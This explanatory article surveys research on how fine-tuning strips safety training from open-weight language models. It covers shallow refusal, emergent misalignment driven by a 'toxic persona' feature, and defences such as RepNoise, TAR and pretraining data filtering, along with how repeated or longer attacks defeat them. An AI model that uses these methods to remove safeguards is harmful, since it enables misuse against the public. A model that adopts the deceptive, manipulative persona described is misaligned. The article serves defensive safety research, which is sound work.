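Latent adversarial training, circuit breakers and consistency training all protect a model by changing its weights, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can change those weights again. Unlike a jailbreak or a steering vector, fine-tuning affects how the model represents every later prompt.

To see why, take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W. One training step on an example with input x changes the matrix by

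ΔW = −η g xᵀ

where η is the step size and g is the gradient, the direction in which moving the layer's output would raise the loss fastest. For another input z, the layer's output then moves by

ΔW z = −η (x · z) g

The output for z moves along the same line as the output for the training example, by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. If η is 0.1, x is (2, 1) and z is (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and the output for z moves by −0.3g. Only an input at right angles to x, such as (1, −2), keeps its old output. Activations for different texts usually share large components, so even training on harmless text can shift how a model represents harmful requests.

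### From the first findings to current models

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, drew attention to the problem soon after Meta released its Llama models and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi's team found that fine-tuning could undo safety training, and that fine-tuning on common harmless datasets also weakened it, though less.

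Hossain and colleagues confirmed both findings on newer models in their 2026 benchmark. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully a reply helps with a harmful request. For each model and kind of tampering, they searched for the version that raised this score most without reducing the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. This limit matters because a badly damaged model may comply with requests but be useless. Without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent.

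All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one kind of tampering. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. The 0.35 is higher than harmless fine-tuning would usually produce, because the researchers kept the most harmful result of 40 trials. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test, where one form of harmful fine-tuning brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and the 8B version to 0.83.

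### Why refusal is easy to undo

Safety training seems to act mainly on the start of a reply, as Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). A reply that begins with "I can't" will normally continue as a refusal, so training doesn't need to change the model's later predictions much.

Suppose safety training makes a certain harmful reply a million times less probable. If it does this by making each of the first three tokens 100 times less probable, then once those tokens are in place, the rest of the reply is as probable as it was before safety training. If training instead spreads the reduction evenly over 100 tokens, each becomes only about 1.15 times less probable, and after the first three the rest of the reply is still about 660,000 times less probable than before. Fine-tuning can undo the first reduction more easily because it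 needs to change the model's predictions at only a few positions.

The order of the training data can extend the effect further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged order with standard training in three models. With the staged order, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models also became more robust to attacks that supply the start of a harmful reply, but this does not show they would withstand fine-tuning.

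Models continue to represent harmfulness deep into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal was weak in the reply's own tokens but clear when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and that it became clearer as the reply grew longer. The shallow part of safety training may therefore be the link between recognising harm and refusing. That would explain why Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness monitor still worked after they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

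Refusal also depends on a small share of a model's weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Boyi Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied this by removing parts of models and observing the effect. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result as showing that safety mechanisms occupy a small proportion of the weights, and cites probing studies in which harmful abilities survived safety training. Fine-tuning can then restore those abilities without teaching them again, and can leave most of the model's other knowledge intact.

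### Measuring how soon a model gives way

If harmful fine-tuning eventually overcomes refusal in every model, a test that checks only the final result gives them all the same grade. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured how soon it happens. If c(t) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers after t training steps, the onset is

t₀.₈ = min{t : c(t) ≥ 0.8}

The researchers tested each model on 60 requests every five steps and averaged the results over three runs. The base models reached the threshold after 10 steps for Gemma 2 2B, 16.7 for Llama 3.2 3B and 25 for Qwen 2.5 3B. The dissociated models, which they had built to refuse normally but stop refusing under a small displacement, had all reached it by the first check at step 5. These models may have reached it earlier, so the gap could be larger than measured.

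The dissociated models started out at least as safe as their base models and ended up equally compromised, but they got there faster. Only this difference in speed showed that their weights had been closer to those of a compliant model. They were also compromised first when the harmful training data came from a source the researchers had not used to build them, so they were not just repeating examples they had already seen.

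However, onset is a poor way to compare different models. Among the bases, Qwen lasted longest under fine-tuning but gave way most often when the researchers displaced its activations, while Gemma gave way soonest under fine-tuning but least often under displacement. The number of steps also depends on how large each step is. Running 25 steps takes an attacker hardly more effort than running five, so a later onset in this range is a sign of a sturdier model but not a real obstacle to an attack.

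### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Besides removing refusal, fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour called emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 in models trained on bad examples such as insecure code. Training could have this broad effect if it shifted a representation of the sort of character who would write insecure code, since behaviour could then change wherever that character would act differently from the original model. Shifting only a representation of insecure code should change little else.

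Wang and colleagues found evidence for such characters in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and steering along it could make a model more or less misaligned.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the causal tests on four open models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering an aligned model along a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought their rates close to normal.

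As with refusal, the feature may not be the only cause, even though steering works in both directions. But separately trained models seem to change in similar ways. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which such models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space.

A developer might try to block this direction during fine-tuning, but penalising it has not worked well. In one study that the 2026 paper cites, misalignment returned during a second pass through the data, and in another, the same trait developed along other directions. The paper's own method removes the relevant component outright, and misalignment did not return during a second pass, which is promising, though the test was short.

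Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse emergent misalignment, even when the data had nothing to do with safety. They could also sometimes use the toxic persona feature to detect misalignment before misbehaviour appeared in the model's sampled replies. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could check for the feature after each run, though anyone with a copy of the weights could skip the check.

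### Trying to remove what an attacker would restore

Rosati and colleagues wanted a defence that would keep working without the developer's involvement. Besides resisting harmful fine-tuning, a defended model should keep its abilities, resist kinds of harm missing from its defensive training, and remain trainable on harmless tasks. Their method, representation noising or RepNoise, minimises

L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

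where L_harmless and L_harmful are the model's prediction losses on harmless and harmful text. The minus sign makes training raise the harmful loss. L_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise at each layer, and α and β set the weights of the terms.

The noise term is meant to remove details of a request from the activations so that the reply cannot depend on them. But the software compares activations for many texts with a sample of noise, and a good match does not prove that the details are gone. For example, if one request always produces +1 and another always produces −1, the values together look like coin tosses, but each still identifies its request.

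In the original tests on Llama 2 7B, harmful fine-tuning raised a harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74. With RepNoise, the score never exceeded 0.13, even after training on 10,000 harmful examples. Extra refusal training gave no protection, with scores of 0.74 to 0.76.

Tamper-resistant training, or TAR, comes from Tamirisa and colleagues, who introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). In the version for dangerous knowledge, training first pushes the activations for dangerous topics towards random vectors. It then simulates attacks and trains the model to withstand them. In general form, such methods minimise

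L(θ) + λ R(θ′)

where θ stands for the released weights, θ′ for the weights after a simulated attack, and R for a penalty if the attack succeeds. This resembles latent adversarial training, except that the inner step changes the weights instead of the activations. The developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested the released versions of both defences and found that ordinary variation between training runs could defeat them. The original RepNoise test used a fixed order of training examples, so it gave the same result every time. In five runs with random orders, the most harmful RepNoise model was sometimes about as harmful as an undefended one. For TAR, the best run of each attack restored accuracy on questions about hazardous biology to over 60 per cent, only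 slightly below the original model's score, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result. If one attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Averaging the attack's success rate over runs therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether RepNoise and TAR had removed the harmful information from the models. After training on unrelated text, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions, and the TAR model regained much of its knowledge of hazardous biology. The models could not have learned this information from unrelated text, so both defences had evidently hidden much of it instead of removing it. An earlier version of TAR rose in accuracy from about 25 to over 45 per cent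 without retraining, when the researchers put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers.

### Defences under longer and stronger attacks

An attacker can decide how long to train an open model after its developer has chosen a defence and released it. Suppose a defence keeps a model safe as long as its weights stay within a distance of 1 from their released values, and each training step moves them by at most 0.01. The guarantee then covers 100 steps, but the attacker can take more.

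In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue that all 15 defences they reviewed have some limit of this kind. Some protect a bounded region around the released weights or activations, and others prepare the model for a short simulated attack. A few try to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

They tested six of these defences on four models against three versions of a long attack, 72 runs in total. Every defended model became more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale, though the smallest increase was only 0.02. In the strongest attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

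One defence, called VAA, kept Zephyr 7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but it lowered the model's average score on four tests of ability from 0.66 to 0.43 before any attack. Another defence was meant to make harmful training destructive. On the same model, the strongest attack reduced ability only from 0.57 to 0.50 while raising harmfulness from 0.03 to 0.52, which would hardly have deterred an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once and did not test RepNoise or TAR under the same attack.

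Hossain and colleagues' benchmark includes TAR, along with versions of Llama 3 8B trained with latent adversarial perturbations, circuit breakers or removal of the refusal direction. Most of these defences did not reduce harmfulness after tampering. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format accounted for 0.08 of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest. A variant of circuit breakers reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, from 0.35 to 0.26, but did not change the average score after malicious tampering.

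Defences did better against a short attack with mostly harmless data. When the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this case, harmfulness after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 in the Llama 3 8B base model. Such defences may therefore be useful against accidents, or where a company limits how much customers can fine-tune its models, but they do not make it safe to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

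### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A model cannot recover knowledge that it never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In the strictest version, they discarded every document flagged by a list of keywords, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a classifier cleared some of the flagged documents for use in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total compute and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

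The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The original questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gave 46 per cent accuracy. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model was not shown the options together.

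This is how the approach compares with the two earlier ones:

| Method | What it changes | Fine-tuning withstood | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation noising | Activations for harmful text | 10,000 harmful examples in the original tests, but some repeated runs failed | No loss of general ability in the original tests |
| Tamper-resistant training | Activations for dangerous topics, and the response to further training | 5,000 steps claimed, but later tests recovered most of the knowledge within 1,000 | Large loss of general ability |
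| Data filtering | What the model learns in the first place | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | Pretraining from scratch, and loss of legitimate knowledge near the filtered topic |

The amounts are only roughly comparable, because the RepNoise tests measured willingness to answer harmful questions, while the other tests measured knowledge. A more informative difference is that fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Filtering had kept the information out by the standard that RepNoise and TAR failed.

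Ten thousand steps is still not much training. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder for attackers than running more steps. Creating the stand-in questions and documents cost over $200,000, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

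A filtered model can also use information it has never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help.

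Filtering pretraining data seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. Models whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a fact comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. Vetter and colleagues searched for pretraining text related to the features that cause emergent misalignment and found stories about villains and domination. Removing such stories might not remove the tendency, since a model could also learn about cruelty from history or the news. Removing them might even make the model worse at recognising behaviour to avoid. Training otherwise identical models with and without the stories would test these possibilities.
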